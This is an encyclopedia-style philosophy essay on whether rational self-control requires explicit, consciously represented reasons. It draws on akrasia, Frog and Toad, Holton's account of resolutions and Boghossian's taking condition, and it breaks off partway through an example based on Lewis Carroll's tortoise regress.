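# Whether rational self-control requires explicit, consciously represented reasons

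## What self-control is, and what the question asks

Self-control is the capacity to act as one intends, or as one judges best, despite a competing motive. Greek philosophers were debating it in Socrates' time. Psychologists, decision theorists and neuroscientists now study it too, mostly using everyday examples such as a dieter tempted by cake or a smoker tempted by cigarettes. Philosophers have borrowed one example from "Cookies", a children's story in Arnold Lobel's *Frog and Toad Together* (1972).

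*Review of Frog and Toad Together*, by Matthews, retells a story in which Frog and Toad keep eating cookies that Toad has baked. Frog says with his mouth full that they should stop because they will soon be sick. Toad agrees, but they eat one last cookie and then one very last cookie. Frog decides they need will power, which he defines as "trying hard not to do something that you really want to do". He puts the remaining cookies in a box, ties a string round it, and uses a ladder to put it on a high shelf. At each step Toad points out how they could still get the cookies: they can open the box, cut the string and climb the ladder. Frog finally takes the cookies outside and gives them to the birds. He tells Toad that they have no cookies left but plenty of will power. Toad replies, as quoted in the magazine Little Village, that Frog may keep it all, and says, "I am going home now to bake a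 cake."

### Temptation, better judgement and akrasia

Temptation here means any motivation that competes with what the agent intends or judges best, such as the pull of the next cookie. It can involve fear as well as appetite. Henden (2008), in *What is Self-Control?*, points out that someone paralysed by fear in a dangerous situation needs self-control to master the fear, and Sripada (2021), in *The atoms of self-control*, gives the example of a person who stops himself from fleeing an approaching pit bull. People can also fail to do what they intend without failing at self-control. Henden imagines a woman at a vending machine who means to buy a decaf, also fancies a cappuccino, and is surprised to find that she has pushed the cappuccino button. If she simply was not paying attention, she has made a slip, whereas people who fail at self-control usually know perfectly well what they are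 doing.

Frog and Toad hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) calls a better judgement, which is a verdict on which option is better, all things considered. The verdict may be hasty or false, but it must be an overall one. A woman who picks a week in Paris over a cheaper week in Peoria goes against her judgement about price, but this isn't puzzling, because she thinks Paris is the better choice overall. The puzzling case is a person who does one thing while convinced that another would be better overall.

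Acting in that way, freely and intentionally, is called akrasia (Greek for a lack of mastery), or weakness of will. Donald Davidson's 1970 definition, as given in the encyclopedia, has three conditions: the agent does *b* intentionally, he believes that an alternative *a* is open to him, and he judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do *a* than *b*. If *b* is eating and *a* is stopping, Toad seems to meet all three when he cries that they must stop as he eats another cookie.

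Socrates would say that Toad only looks akratic, because he denied that anyone is. On his view, nobody acts against what he judges best except through ignorance, so Toad must no longer have held that judgement by the time he reached for the cookie. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, thinks this contradicts what anyone can observe, though he takes seriously the question of what such a person might be ignorant of. A more modern way to deny akrasia is to say that the agent could not help himself. The encyclopedia answers with J. L. Austin's story of a college dinner where the ice cream is divided into segments, one for each diner. Austin takes two. He succumbs calmly, without snatching them or wolfing them down, and it would be strange to call him powerless.

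The opposite of akrasia is enkrateia, or "continence" in older translations. Aristotle's continent man knows that his appetites are bad and refuses to follow them because of his "rational principle". He needs self-control because he has these appetites. Aristotle also distinguishes akrasia from vice. The intemperate person stands by his choice and does not repent, while the person who lacks self-control acts against his own choice and tends to regret it.

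Some writers separate weakness of will from akrasia. Richard Holton, whose view *The varying rationality of weakness of the will* discusses alongside Davidson's, thinks a weak-willed person revises an intention after a reconsideration she should not have made. A dieter who decides, all things considered, that she had better eat the pastry but sticks to her diet is akratic but not weak-willed, because she has kept her intention. In Henden's example, a sudden, unexpected desire for a drink overwhelms Jones, but he judges on the spot that he should abstain, and he refuses. Jones shows self-control without having any earlier resolution to keep. These cases are why the definition of self-control given above names both intention and better judgement. The definition also has to account for people who steel themselves to do what they judge worse, which Alfred Mele calls "errant self-control". In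 *Value-deflationist self-control*, Koi (2026) counts this use of self-control against the standard conception.

### Resisting now and arranging for later

Frog tries two kinds of self-control. When he calls for will power while reaching for a cookie, he is hoping for synchronic self-control. Juan Pablo Bermúdez (2021), in *The skill of self-control*, defines this as the ability to overcome a temptation that is currently active and stronger than the commitment it opposes. The box, the string and the shelf are examples of diachronic self-control, which means acting now to forestall a temptation one expects later. Henden's example is a would-be ex-smoker who makes sure there are no cigarettes in the house because she knows she will want one after her coffee the next morning.

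José Luis Bermúdez's *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality* sets out how decision theorists distinguish two ways of resisting temptation. At time *t*₁ an agent resolves to pursue a larger, later benefit, LL. At *t*₂ she can abandon it for a smaller, sooner reward, SS, which attracts her more at that moment. In "sophisticated choice", she removes the option of SS at *t*₁, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast, or as people do when they give a friend their car keys before a party. This leaves her with LL − δ, where δ is what she loses by removing the option. In "resolute choice", she keeps both options open and holds out for LL at *t*₂. If she does neither, she takes SS.

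Frog's δ is large, since he gives up every remaining cookie. The joke in his last line is that will power is no longer needed once the birds have eaten them, and Toad's plan to bake a cake suggests that Toad hasn't changed much. But the two sorts of control are harder to separate in the story than in the diagram. The temptation was already active when Frog tied the string, so he had to stop eating long enough to tie it, and that took a little synchronic self-control. *Frog and Toad Lose Control* (Smith and Kennett 2004) uses the story to pose a paradox about this sort of moment: how can anyone try not to do what he most wants to do?

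Trying to control oneself is also different from succeeding. *Breaking Beyond the Borders of the Brain* distinguishes a person who gives in with little or no resistance from a dieter who fights her craving for chocolate cake but eats a slice anyway. Resistance counts as successful self-control only if the resulting conduct accords with her goal, or at least does not hinder it.

### Who counts as having it

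Self-control matters because people use it to sort agents into kinds. Henden calls it a central concept in the debate about responsible agency. Juan Pablo Bermúdez observes that when we praise people for exerting self-control, or blame them for failing to, we assume that it is in some significant sense up to them. In English law, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 allows a killer a partial defence to murder if an abnormality of mental functioning, arising from a recognised medical condition, explains the killing and substantially impaired his ability to understand the nature of his conduct, form a rational judgement, or exercise self-control. The Act lists rational judgement and self-control separately, so a defendant may have kept one and lost the other.

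Philosophers have also treated self-control as a mark of rationality. José Luis Bermúdez notes that Socrates, Plato and Aristotle disagreed about how it works, but all saw it as a rational ideal and weak-willed behaviour as a paradigm of practical irrationality. He adds that some philosophers of the Indian Nyāya tradition treated self-control as a distinguishing mark of the conscious. Harry Frankfurt made something close to self-control a mark of persons. For Frankfurt, a person has volitions about which of her desires should move her, which a "wanton" lacks. In a 1971 passage quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, he says that she exercises freedom of the will in making her will conform to these volitions. An unwilling addict has such volitions but cannot make his will conform to them.

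Rational self-control, as the term is used here, is self-control that succeeds because the agent is sensitive to her reasons. If that sensitivity requires explicit, conscious reasons, then many animals and small children may lack rational self-control, and so may adults on the many occasions when they turn something down without thinking. The question also arises for artificial agents, now that papers such as *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) discuss akrasia in them. If sensitivity requires something less, more agents count as having rational self-control, and it becomes doubtful whether self-control can still distinguish responsible agents or persons from others.

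### Six ways to have a reason

The phrase "explicit, consciously represented reasons" packs several requirements together. Let a reason be a fact that counts for or against an action, such as the fact that smoking damages the lungs. An agent can stand to that fact in at least six ways:

- (a) she responds to it: she would act differently if the fact were different;
- (b) she represents it: something in her mind stands for the fact;
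- (c) she represents it as a reason, that is, as counting for or against what she might do;
- (d) it is accessible to consciousness: she could become aware of it, for instance if someone asked;
- (e) she consciously accesses it at the time of acting;
- (f) she states it in words.

From here on, "explicit" means that the agent represents the reason as a reason. "Conscious" can mean either that the agent can bring the reason to mind or that the agent currently has it in mind, and many disagreements depend on this ambiguity.

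Henden's character Sue can help distinguish the six. She wants a cigarette that is in front of her. In every version of the case considered here, she refuses it, and only what goes on inside her changes.

Start with a Sue whom smoking has made cough all winter, until the coughing has worn the charm off cigarettes. She refuses, and she would not have refused if smoking had never hurt her, so her conduct responds to a fact that counts against smoking. But nothing in her need stand for that fact. Each cough made the packet a little less attractive and left no record of why. (One could call the lowered attraction a representation of how good the cigarette is. It is still not a representation of the coughing.)

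In Henden's own example, Sue's therapist has taught her to visualise a pair of cancerous lungs whenever she feels the urge to smoke. The thought revolts her, and she doesn't smoke. This Sue does represent the harm. Henden also supposes that she judges she has most reason not to smoke. Even without that judgement, though, her disgust at the picture might well be enough to stop her, just as an unpleasant remark at dinner can put someone off her soup. She would then represent the harm without taking it to count against smoking. Schrynemakers argues in *Animal Morality* that non-human animals can similarly act on emotions such as concern without being aware of their reasons as reasons.

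It is harder to find a Sue who represents something as a reason and cannot bring it to mind. Suppose that her father died of a lung disease, and that somewhere in her mind this weighs against the pleasure of a cigarette, but not of a chocolate one. Yet if a friend asks, she sincerely says that her father has nothing to do with her choice, and no amount of reflection changes her answer. It is hard to say what would show that she treats his death as a reason, rather than merely being moved by it. Anyone who thinks that taking a fact as a reason involves being able to bring it to mind will say that this Sue is impossible. Juan Pablo Bermúdez discusses processes, described in cognitive science, that estimate the costs and benefits of different ways of resisting a temptation without the agent experiencing them. He says that these processes are arguably responsive to the agent's reasons, although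 they involve no conscious weighing. Even if they are, it doesn't follow that they represent anything *as* a reason.

The next gap is an everyday one. Deep in conversation, Sue waves the packet away and goes on talking. A minute later her friend asks why, and she answers at once that it is her lungs. She could have thought of them at any time, and when she refused she did not. (Her ready answer shows that the reason was within reach. It does not yet show that it was what moved her hand.)

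Finally, Sue may have her reason consciously in mind without putting it into words, even silently. She pauses, pictures herself gasping on the stairs to her flat, takes that to settle the matter, and pushes the packet back across the table. Juan Pablo Bermúdez thinks much conscious deliberation works this way. Someone deciding where to put a sofa in an empty room can measure and calculate, but she can also look round the room, imagine the sofa in one spot after another, and pick the best one. He calls this flexible practical reasoning, and counts it as real reasoning because the person is consciously aiming at a conclusion about what to do.

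Someone can reach a high level on the scale without meeting all the lower ones. Frog consciously represents the fact that they will soon be sick as a reason to stop, and says it aloud, but his eating does not respond to it at all. People can also state a reason they did not act on. Sue might say "my lungs" when she actually refused because it was the wrong brand. Her stated reasoning would then not be faithful, meaning that it would not report what produced her action.

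Some writers do not separate responding to a reason from representing it as a reason. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, describes reasons-responsiveness as a capacity to "think and plan explicitly in terms of reasons". On that usage, the Sue with the winter cough is not responsive to reasons at all. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó, writing about belief, distinguish unreflective from reflective responsiveness to reasons, and hold that many animals are clearly capable of the unreflective kind. A definition of responsiveness that requires explicitness would settle without argument whether a creature can respond to reasons that it does not represent as reasons.

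The first question is which of the six relations, from responding to a reason to stating it, rational self-control requires. The second is whether it also requires an inference, in which the agent moves from the reason to a conclusion about what to do and acts because she has drawn it. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Sue could be conscious of the state of her lungs as a reason, but refuse only because the thought disgusts her, without drawing any conclusion. And if people can infer unconsciously, she could reason her way to refusing while thinking only about the conversation.

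## Rational and non-rational self-control

When Sue pictures the stairs to her flat and pushes the packet back across the table, her self-control is rational in two senses. She acts in line with her judgment that she shouldn't smoke, and her reason against smoking is what stops her. The distinction hardly matters in a case like hers, where both senses apply, but self-control can be rational in either sense without the other.

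The table gives a case of each combination. Ryan comes from Coates's *The Enkratic Requirement*. Bruce comes from Alfred Mele and the drinker from Jeanette Kennett, both as Koi retells them. The methods that Bruce and the drinker use to keep going are additions to the original cases.

| | Works through sensitivity to reasons | Works some other way |
|---|---|---|
| **Serves the agent's better judgement** | Sue thinks of the stairs, takes that to settle the matter, and refuses the cigarette. | Ryan believes he should exercise for his health but is too lazy. He drags himself to the gym only to please his boss. |
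| **Serves conduct the agent judges worse** | Bruce joins a break-in against his better judgement. He masters his fear by reminding himself that his friends will drop him if he runs. | A drinker who judges that she should stop gets another glass past her nausea by humming. |

Bruce's place in the table is open to dispute. By his own lights the reasons come out against the break-in, so he isn't responding to their balance. He does respond to one of them, though: if his friends lost their nerve and went home, he would go too. He is sensitive to a reason, but not to his reasons taken together. (Huckleberry Finn, who thinks he ought to turn in the runaway slave Jim and doesn't, may be a better case for the same cell.)

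### What the self-control serves

Most philosophers have characterised self-control by what it serves. Donald Davidson and Mele tie it to the agent's better judgement, Kennett ties it to her values, and Annemarie Kalis describes it as the rule of rational agency over the appetites. Koi, who criticises these views, groups them into one "standard conception", on which self-control aligns behaviour with a more valuable motive when a less valuable one competes with it. The value can be moral or prudential, and it can be merely perceived by the agent. Koi thinks all versions of the conception assume that the agent ranks her options first and can then use self-control only for the option she ranked higher. On that assumption, the bottom row of the table should be empty.

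Harðarson (2015), in *Rational Self-Control*, sets out a demanding version for rational self-control in particular. An agent has it if and only if she meets four conditions, which form a chain from her reasons to her action:

1. What she has strong overall reason to do, given the available knowledge, determines her belief about what is best.
2. That belief determines any decision, intention or resolution she makes.
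3. If a desire determines her action, her intention determines that desire, or her belief about what is best does so where she has formed no intention.
4. Her belief, her intention or her desire determines what she does.

Any of the links can break. A smoker may persuade himself, despite everything he has read, that his cigarettes are harmless. He may know they are harmful but never decide to quit. He may decide to quit but then act on a craving that his decision hasn't changed. Or he may reach for the packet without any belief, intention or desire prompting him to. Harðarson uses the chain to sort theories of addiction. George Ainslie places the addict's failure at the second link, and Timothy Schroeder at the fourth.

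Bruce breaks the second link because he decides on the break-in against his belief about what is best. Ryan breaks it too. His intention to exercise agrees with his belief about what is best, but it came from his boss's hint rather than from that belief. Because Harðarson's conditions contain the word "determines", they concern how self-control works as well as what is best. They do not require the belief to be conscious or the reasons for it to be explicit.

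The conditions may also be too strict. Koi describes Andy, who has time to do either the dishes or the laundry. He judges the two equally valuable, decides on the dishes, and on his way to the kitchen has to coax himself to forget the laundry. Andy has no belief about which chore is best that could have determined his decision, so under the second condition he lacks rational self-control. Smith, in *Beyond Belief and Desire*, argues that rational agents have a capacity simply to pick when their desires leave them indifferent, as shoppers do when they face a row of identical cereal boxes. If picking is itself a rational capacity, a decision can be rational even when the agent doesn't believe that one option is best.

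Koi proposes dropping the ranking. On his "value-deflationist" conception, which he develops from Richard Holton's work, self-control is whatever an agent does to align her behaviour with her intention despite a competing motivation. An intention here is a practical commitment to a plan of action, and the plan may be good, bad or neither. Bruce intends to take part in the break-in but is scared, so he exercises self-control when he steadies himself. Kennett's alcoholic may likewise need self-control to keep drinking.

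Two of Koi's cases are harder to dismiss than that of a frightened burglar. Johnny's misogynistic boss takes out his bad days on the women in the office. Johnny feels moved to defend them, but makes an effort to hold himself back. He believes his reasons for staying silent are just excuses, and he is disgusted with himself. Jenny is a professional athlete who has decided it would be best to quit because of her injuries. She can afford to retire, and she has come to resent the sport. She keeps training anyway, with a strict diet and sleep schedule, and needs more self-control than ever now that training hurts. It would be odd to say that her effort stopped counting as self-control when she decided it would be best to quit.

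Mele redescribes such cases to keep them within the standard conception. Bruce may rank staying out of the house above breaking in, but he may also rank showing fortitude above giving in to fear. Under the second description, he does serve something he ranks higher. Koi replies that this is too easy, because with enough imagination one can find a suitable background project for anybody. Jenny's, for example, might be to lead a life of rigorous accomplishment. Redescription can just as easily make apparent self-control look like a failure of it. The dieter who refuses cake may really value its flavour above her diet, which is only a temptation that oppressive beauty ideals have put in her way. She would then be the one who errs, much like Bruce under pressure from his friends. Koi sees no principled reason to prefer redescriptions in one direction over the other, and adds that anyone who relies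 on them must find out which of an agent's projects she values most, and allow for self-deception, before being able to say whether she controlled herself.

One could instead argue that people always rank their options and that their choices reveal the ranking. Koi answers that if *all* behaviour follows a ranking, then following one cannot help define self-control.

The point about reversal shows that such cases are easy to redescribe, but not that redescribing them is always wrong. Jenny might, if asked, agree that she cares most about accomplishment. Johnny is the better counterexample, because redescribing him requires crediting him with a verdict he explicitly disowns. Koi also claims that errant self-control is common, but offers little support beyond the familiarity of people like Johnny and Jenny. He doesn't need that claim, though, because one real counterexample is enough to refute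 a definition.

Henden would still not call Bruce self-controlled. He argues that self-control is control over one's *self* as well as one's action, and that the self consists of the desires and values a person endorses and is prepared to defend with reasons. Bruce's wish to join in pulls him away from what he takes himself to have most reason to do, so he controls his action but not himself. Henden allows, however, that Bruce may be exercising will-power, and Koi says that what he calls self-control is the faculty Holton calls willpower. Much of this disagreement is therefore about terminology. All of them can accept that people have some capacity to hold to a course against a contrary motive, and that they can use it to do things they judge worse. Koi compares it to reason, which people use both to resolve international crises and to create them.

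### How the self-control works

A person can act in line with their judgement by accident. Coates describes Sara, who is tipsy and believes that she should have only non-alcoholic drinks for the rest of the evening, but decides to have another beer anyway. By mistake, she picks a non-alcoholic one. She does what she believes she should, but no one would credit her with self-control.

Ryan's case is subtler, since he does intend to do what he believes he should. Coates calls this being "enkratic", and says that Ryan is enkratic in the wrong way. Ryan himself recognises that his tendency to fawn on his boss is not a source of reasons. If the boss lost interest in fitness, Ryan would presumably stop exercising, even though his health would be no better than before.

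A more general account of the difference begins with Michael Smith, who explains rational conduct by two capacities. Cohen and Handfield, in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, call them evaluation (the capacity to make the judgement the evidence supports) and decision (the capacity to form the intention to act on that judgement). In *Rational Capacities*, Smith (2009) applies them to Gary Watson's example of a woman who takes a drink that will leave her unfit to meet her obligations. She is reckless if she has the capacity for evaluation but fails to use it. She is weak if she judges correctly but fails to use her capacity for decision. If she lacks the capacity for decision, she may be under a compulsion, and she has an excuse.

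Someone can get the right result without using such a capacity. Cohen and Handfield imagine a man who has trained for years to recite pi to 167 decimal places. On the day of the competition, a benefactor who fears the man will fail uses a brain implant to take control of his vocal cords. The right digits come out of the man's mouth, but he hasn't exercised his capacity to recite them.

Cohen and Handfield apply this to Rosemary, a pregnant woman in an example modelled on ones by Frank Jackson. Her religion and moral views lead her to judge that she ought not to end the pregnancy. She decides to have an abortion anyway, but at the clinic she loses her nerve because she is afraid of the pain. She leaves, which is what she had judged best. Cohen and Handfield deny that this shows strength of will. They argue that someone exercises the capacity for decision only if her intention causally depends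 on her judgement, and Rosemary would have left whatever she judged. They think she was weak twice, first in deciding against her judgement and then in failing to stick to her decision, and that the two failures cancelled out. They stay neutral on a version of the story in which her judgement unconsciously produces the fear, where the fear might be helping her respond to her reasons.

In *Beyond Belief and Desire*, Smith tests whether a judgement explains an action by asking what the agent would otherwise have done. John wants to get muscly, and thinks he can do so either by exercising a lot or, sooner, by exercising less and taking pills. He takes the pills. If he is fully rational about means and ends and merely picked the pills, he would have settled for plain exercise had there been none. If he tends not to form desires for means that take longer to work, he might well have done nothing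 without the pills, even though he acts the same way in both cases when they are available.

The test is useful for a case that Smith counts as rational but that doesn't look rational. In *Quelques énigmes concernant le contrôle de soi* (Smith 2000), a man named Jean is about to eat a piece of chocolate when he starts to imagine it as a lump of fat that will soon be stuck in his stomach. He stops wanting it and puts it down. Jean believes that he shouldn't eat so much chocolate. Smith takes this to be a belief about what Jean would most want if he were fully rational, which includes being well informed, free of distorting influences such as depression, and coherent in his desires. So when Jean most wants the chocolate, he is incoherent by his own standard. Smith argues that rational agents have a general tendency towards coherence, which keeps their beliefs in line with the evidence and can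 also bring a desire back into line with a judgement. In Jean, it does this by making him imagine the fat.

Jean's image of the chocolate as a lump of fat isn't a reason, since chocolate is not a lump of fat, and his disgust at the image isn't an inference. If his self-control is still rational, that is because his judgement controlled what he imagined. Smith infers this from the fact that Jean's strongest desire, to eat, could not have caused him to imagine the fat. But ruling out that desire doesn't establish that his judgement was the cause. Jean may think of fat whenever he looks closely at food. If so, he would also have thought of it on his birthday, when he had decided that he could have some chocolate, and his success in resisting on the ordinary day was luck.

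Cohen and Handfield require, at least as a working idealisation, that the intention depend on the judgement. Coates thinks this gives the judgement too large a role, because the fact that one should exercise is not a further reason to exercise, on top of one's health. It means only that, on balance, one's reasons favour exercising. He instead requires that the belief about what to do and the intention to do it rest on the same considerations. Ryan does not meet this requirement because his belief rests on his health and his intention on his boss. He would meet it if his health moved him directly. Coates thinks a person's intention can even be rational when it goes against her judgement, provided that it responds to good reasons she overlooked in making that judgement.

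### Managing oneself

Suppose a student has decided to get up at six to study for an exam, but at six the bed is warm. She could rehearse her reasons until they got her up. She could plan her breakfast to take her mind off the bed. She could have put the alarm clock across the room the night before, so that she has to get up to silence it. Or she could get up because she is terrified of spiders and sees one on the pillow.

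If she gets up by rehearsing her reasons, her success depends on those reasons. Had the exam been cancelled, rehearsing them would not have worked and she would have gone back to sleep. Koi points out that this method requires having a ranking to rehearse. In his example, Joanna is furious that her husband has invited his racist cousin for the holidays. She thinks that he deserves to be shouted at and that it would be bad to hurt him, and she cannot rank these considerations. If she holds her tongue, she can't do it by rehearsing why silence is better, because she doesn't think it is. Koi concludes that self-control is harder for people who are ambivalent than for people who know what they think.

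Planning breakfast works by crowding out the thought of the bed, not by giving the student a reason to study. Still, she turned her mind to breakfast because she had judged that she should get up, and she wouldn't have bothered on a free day. The clock is less responsive to her reasons, since it will get her out of bed at six even if there is no longer an exam. In the spider case, her reasons play no part. Her conduct comes to match her intention, but she doesn't bring this about, so it hardly counts as self-control.

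The clock example illustrates the difference between judging what to do and managing oneself. When the student judges that she should get up early, she weighs the reasons for and against it, and the exam is what counts. When she puts the clock across the room, she has already made that judgment and is asking what will get a sleepy person out of bed, a question she could also ask about her younger brother. The clock's loudness is a good reason to put it across the room but not a reason to get up early.

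The spider case suggests that when someone chooses a non-rational means of self-control for a reason, the whole exercise is rational. Suppose the student knows about her phobia and leaves a rubber spider where she will see it when she wakes. She leaps out of bed in the same blind panic as before, but now she does so because she judged the previous evening that she should be up at six. Had there been no exam, she would not have put the spider out. The leap itself is no more rational than it was, but the whole exercise, from the evening to the morning, is sensitive to her reasons. Smith's examples of diachronic control have the same structure. Jean can drive to work by a road that avoids the supermarket, leave his money at home, or take along a passenger who will talk him out of stopping.

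This has two limits. First, the plan has to work roughly as she intended. If she trips over the clock in the night and a sprained ankle keeps her awake until six, her judgement causes her to be up on time, but only by a fluke. Cohen and Handfield expect puzzle cases like this, so they treat causal dependence as necessary without claiming that it is sufficient. Second, the exercise is sensitive only to reasons she learns of while she can still change the plan. If the university cancels the exam at midnight, the clock will still wake her. A trained reaction can persist much longer after the reason for it has gone. If a doctor told Henden's Sue that cigarettes could no longer harm her, the cancerous lungs her therapist taught her to visualise might keep appearing for years.

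### Resolutions

The student might do none of these things and get up simply because she resolved to. Holton observes that temptation often changes people's judgements as well as their desires. At six in the morning, it may really seem better to her to sleep for another hour and read with a clear head. Once her judgement has shifted, it can't get her up, but a resolution can. Holton understands a resolution as an intention to do something together with a further intention not to let the first be deflected. It works by keeping her from asking again whether getting up is best, so she never concludes that sleeping is better.

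Bales and Handfield (2021) describe the resulting puzzle, in which what looks rational in light of the agent's present beliefs and desires looks irrational in light of the resolution. Holton, following Michael Bratman, addresses it by assessing the tendency from which the agent acts. Keeping or reconsidering a resolution is rational if it comes from a tendency that is rational to have. It is rational to have a tendency *not* to reconsider when one faces the temptations that the resolution was meant to overcome, or when one's judgement will be worse than when one resolved. It is rational to have a tendency to reconsider when the reasons for the resolution no longer obtain, when circumstances differ importantly from what one expected, or when one made an important mistake in the original reasoning.

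Cohen and Handfield illustrate the benefit of not reconsidering with a diner who has finally ordered the salmon and then sees other delicious dishes go past. If he reconsiders each time, he will have to call the waiter back, and the more he thinks about what he has passed up, the less he will probably enjoy the salmon. They accept Holton's description of the mechanism and treat resolve as a third rational capacity, which restrains deliberation.

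Cohen and Handfield are less happy with Holton's account of why resolve is rational, because the conditions for holding firm and for reconsidering can be met at once. On the doorstep of the clinic, Rosemary is probably a worse judge than she was at home, so she should hold firm. She has also learned that she fears pain more than she realised, so she should reconsider. Either way, she acts from a beneficial tendency and so counts as rational. Holton admits the tension, and thinks that people have to learn from experience which conditions to favour, with those prone to self-deception leaning towards not reconsidering. Cohen and Handfield answer that this makes rational action too easy. They also ask why anyone should stick to a generally useful habit when breaking it would do more good. They suggest instead that resolve is part of being an agent at all, whether or not it pays, because creatures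 whose temptations vary a great deal over time need something that gives their past judgements lasting force. They offer this only as a plausible sketch. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises the more practical doubt that, since temptation makes the reasons for giving in very salient, it is unclear why a second-order intention should withstand it. The paper raises the same doubt about accounts that replace that intention with a desire.

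If Holton is even roughly right about the mechanism, a resolute agent can be sensitive to her reasons without consciously considering them. The student doesn't go over the case for getting up, but if she remembered that the exam was yesterday, she would reconsider and go back to sleep. This readiness to reconsider distinguishes resolve from stubbornness. The example also counts against one strong version of the demand for explicit reasons, which requires the agent to have them consciously in mind when she acts. The student would do well not to think about her reasons, since once she starts weighing them, she will also weigh the reasons for staying in bed. The example is compatible with a weaker demand, because she did consciously consider her reasons when she made the resolution and could still give them if asked.

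### Where the question about explicit reasons falls

If what self-control serves determined whether it was rational, the question of whether rational self-control requires explicit reasons would be mostly settled. An agent would need a better judgement for her self-control to serve, and a better judgement is already a verdict that one option is better than another. A creature that cannot form such verdicts could not have rational self-control. On the standard conception, it would lack self-control of every kind, however long it held out for a larger reward. Koi's conception requires only an intention and a competing motivation, so it leaves the question open.

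Ryan's case gives a further reason to classify self-control as rational or non-rational by how it works. He acts in line with his better judgement, and if someone at the gym asked why he should exercise, he would consciously and sincerely cite his health. But his self-control isn't rational, because those reasons didn't get him to the gym. The question is then whether reasons must be explicit or conscious to produce self-control themselves. Coates's dispute with Cohen and Handfield matters a good deal here. If a reason can move a person only through a verdict about what to do, then at least one step in rational self-control must represent an option as the better one. That step may be unnecessary if Coates is right that considerations can shape an intention directly.

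## The argument for explicit reasons, and what inference requires

One could argue in four steps that rational self-control requires explicit, conscious reasons. The premises of this reconstructed argument come from separate debates about agency, inference and moral responsibility, and none of the philosophers discussed below puts forward all four.

1. Self-control is rational only if the agent's assessment of her reasons controls what she does.
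2. An assessment controls action only through an inference from reasons to action.
3. Inferring requires taking the reasons to support the action.
4. Taking reasons to support an action requires reasons that are explicit and conscious.

If all four are true, an agent without explicit, conscious reasons cannot have rational self-control. That would exclude many everyday successes. For example, Sue's unthinking refusal in mid-conversation would not count unless a reason can be "conscious" merely because she could have brought it to mind.

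### Support for the premises

Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) offers a reason to accept the first premise. Korsgaard points out that people can notice their own desires. Once Sue notices her craving, she can step back and ask whether it gives her a reason to smoke, instead of simply being moved by it. Korsgaard thinks it gives her a reason only if she can endorse acting on it when she reflects. In *Rational Agency*, Marcus cites Korsgaard for the claim that other animals, unlike people, cannot step back, so their aims drive them entirely. On this view, if Sue's fear of cancer happens to outweigh her craving and she assesses neither, one impulse has defeated another and she has not controlled herself.

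The second premise responds to a puzzle about causes. Donald Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope, who realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish to live helped cause the fall, but he did not let go for a reason. A judgement can misfire in the same way. Suppose Sue's judgement that she must not smoke makes her hand shake so badly that she drops the cigarette down a drain. Her judgement caused her to go without, but it didn't control what she did. It plausibly would have if she had concluded from her reasons that she should leave the cigarette alone, and had left it alone because of that. (Coates's view that considerations can shape an intention directly suggests that this isn't the only way.)

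One argument for requiring explicit reasons comes from the philosopher John McDowell, who contrasts an animal that runs from danger with a person who does. The danger is a reason for both to run, but the person can hold back and ask whether this danger, here and now, is reason enough, so she can respond to it *as* a reason. McDowell adds that she need not actually stop and ask, as long as she could.

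In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy connects control with consciousness, arguing that people are responsible for an action only if they are aware of the facts that give it its moral significance. He thinks that conscious information reaches many more of the processes that guide behaviour than unconscious information does, so a person can use it to check what she is doing against the rest of what she believes and values. One of his cases is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987 drove to his parents-in-law's house, apparently while sleepwalking, and killed his mother-in-law. Parks steered around the bends in the road without responding to his own reasons against the attack.

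McDowell and Levy require less than the fourth premise may seem to require. McDowell requires an ability to raise a question. Levy counts a person as aware of a fact that is already guiding her if she could easily bring it to mind. Both conditions are closer to requiring that a person can access her reasons than to requiring that she does. Levy's condition is also about awareness of facts, and a person can be aware of a fact without being aware that it is a reason.

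### The taking condition

The third premise comes from work on belief. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) considers someone who remembers on waking that it rained last night, knows that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that the streets are wet. What makes this an inference?

Inference requires more than the first two beliefs causing the third. Boghossian borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga, in which Plantinga sees a woman called Aline, believes that he sees her, drops his coffee in surprise, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer one from the other. Even direct causation isn't enough. Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, immediately thinks how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but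 he doesn't infer the second from the first.

Boghossian thinks the depressive doesn't take his fun to support his gloomy conclusion. He therefore proposes the taking condition, on which a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The condition would distinguish a Sue who refuses because the picture of diseased lungs disgusts her from one who refuses because she takes the harm to count against smoking.

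The condition also fits the idea that reasoning is something people do. Boghossian (2018), *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, contrasts reasoning with digestion. We hold people responsible for how well they reason, but nobody is directly responsible for how well she digests, even though digestion can also go well or badly. Boghossian concludes that reasoning must be an action, which requires the reasoner to have an aim and a view about how to achieve it. The aim is to work out what one has reason to believe, and the taking supplies the view.

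Both papers concentrate on reasoning that ends in belief, and the earlier one sets practical reasoning aside. The later one gives the form of a practical inference, in which a person intends to go to Paris, believes that if she goes she will buy a ticket, and so forms the intention to buy one. Applying the taking condition to self-control means extending it from belief to intention, which is natural because deciding seems at least as much something people do as concluding that the streets are wet.

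Boghossian also gives some support to the demand for consciousness. He is interested in reasoning in which the person "is either aware, or can become aware" of why she is moving from some beliefs to others. He thinks that if a conclusion simply comes to her, full rationality requires her to ask whether to endorse it and to uncover the reasoning that led to it. But this requirement on full rationality does not automatically apply to every inference, or to every rational act of self-control, such as refusing a cigarette.

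### A smoker and a tortoise

The taking condition faces an old difficulty. In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which a Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid but not the conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this and lets Achilles add it as a third premise, but still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles now needs him to accept that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The same problem arises with each premise they add, so the regress never ends.

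Sue can get into the same trouble. Her reasoning might go as follows, on the model of the ticket to Paris:

- (A) Intention: I shall look after my lungs.
- (B) Belief: If I look after my lungs, I shall refuse this cigarette.
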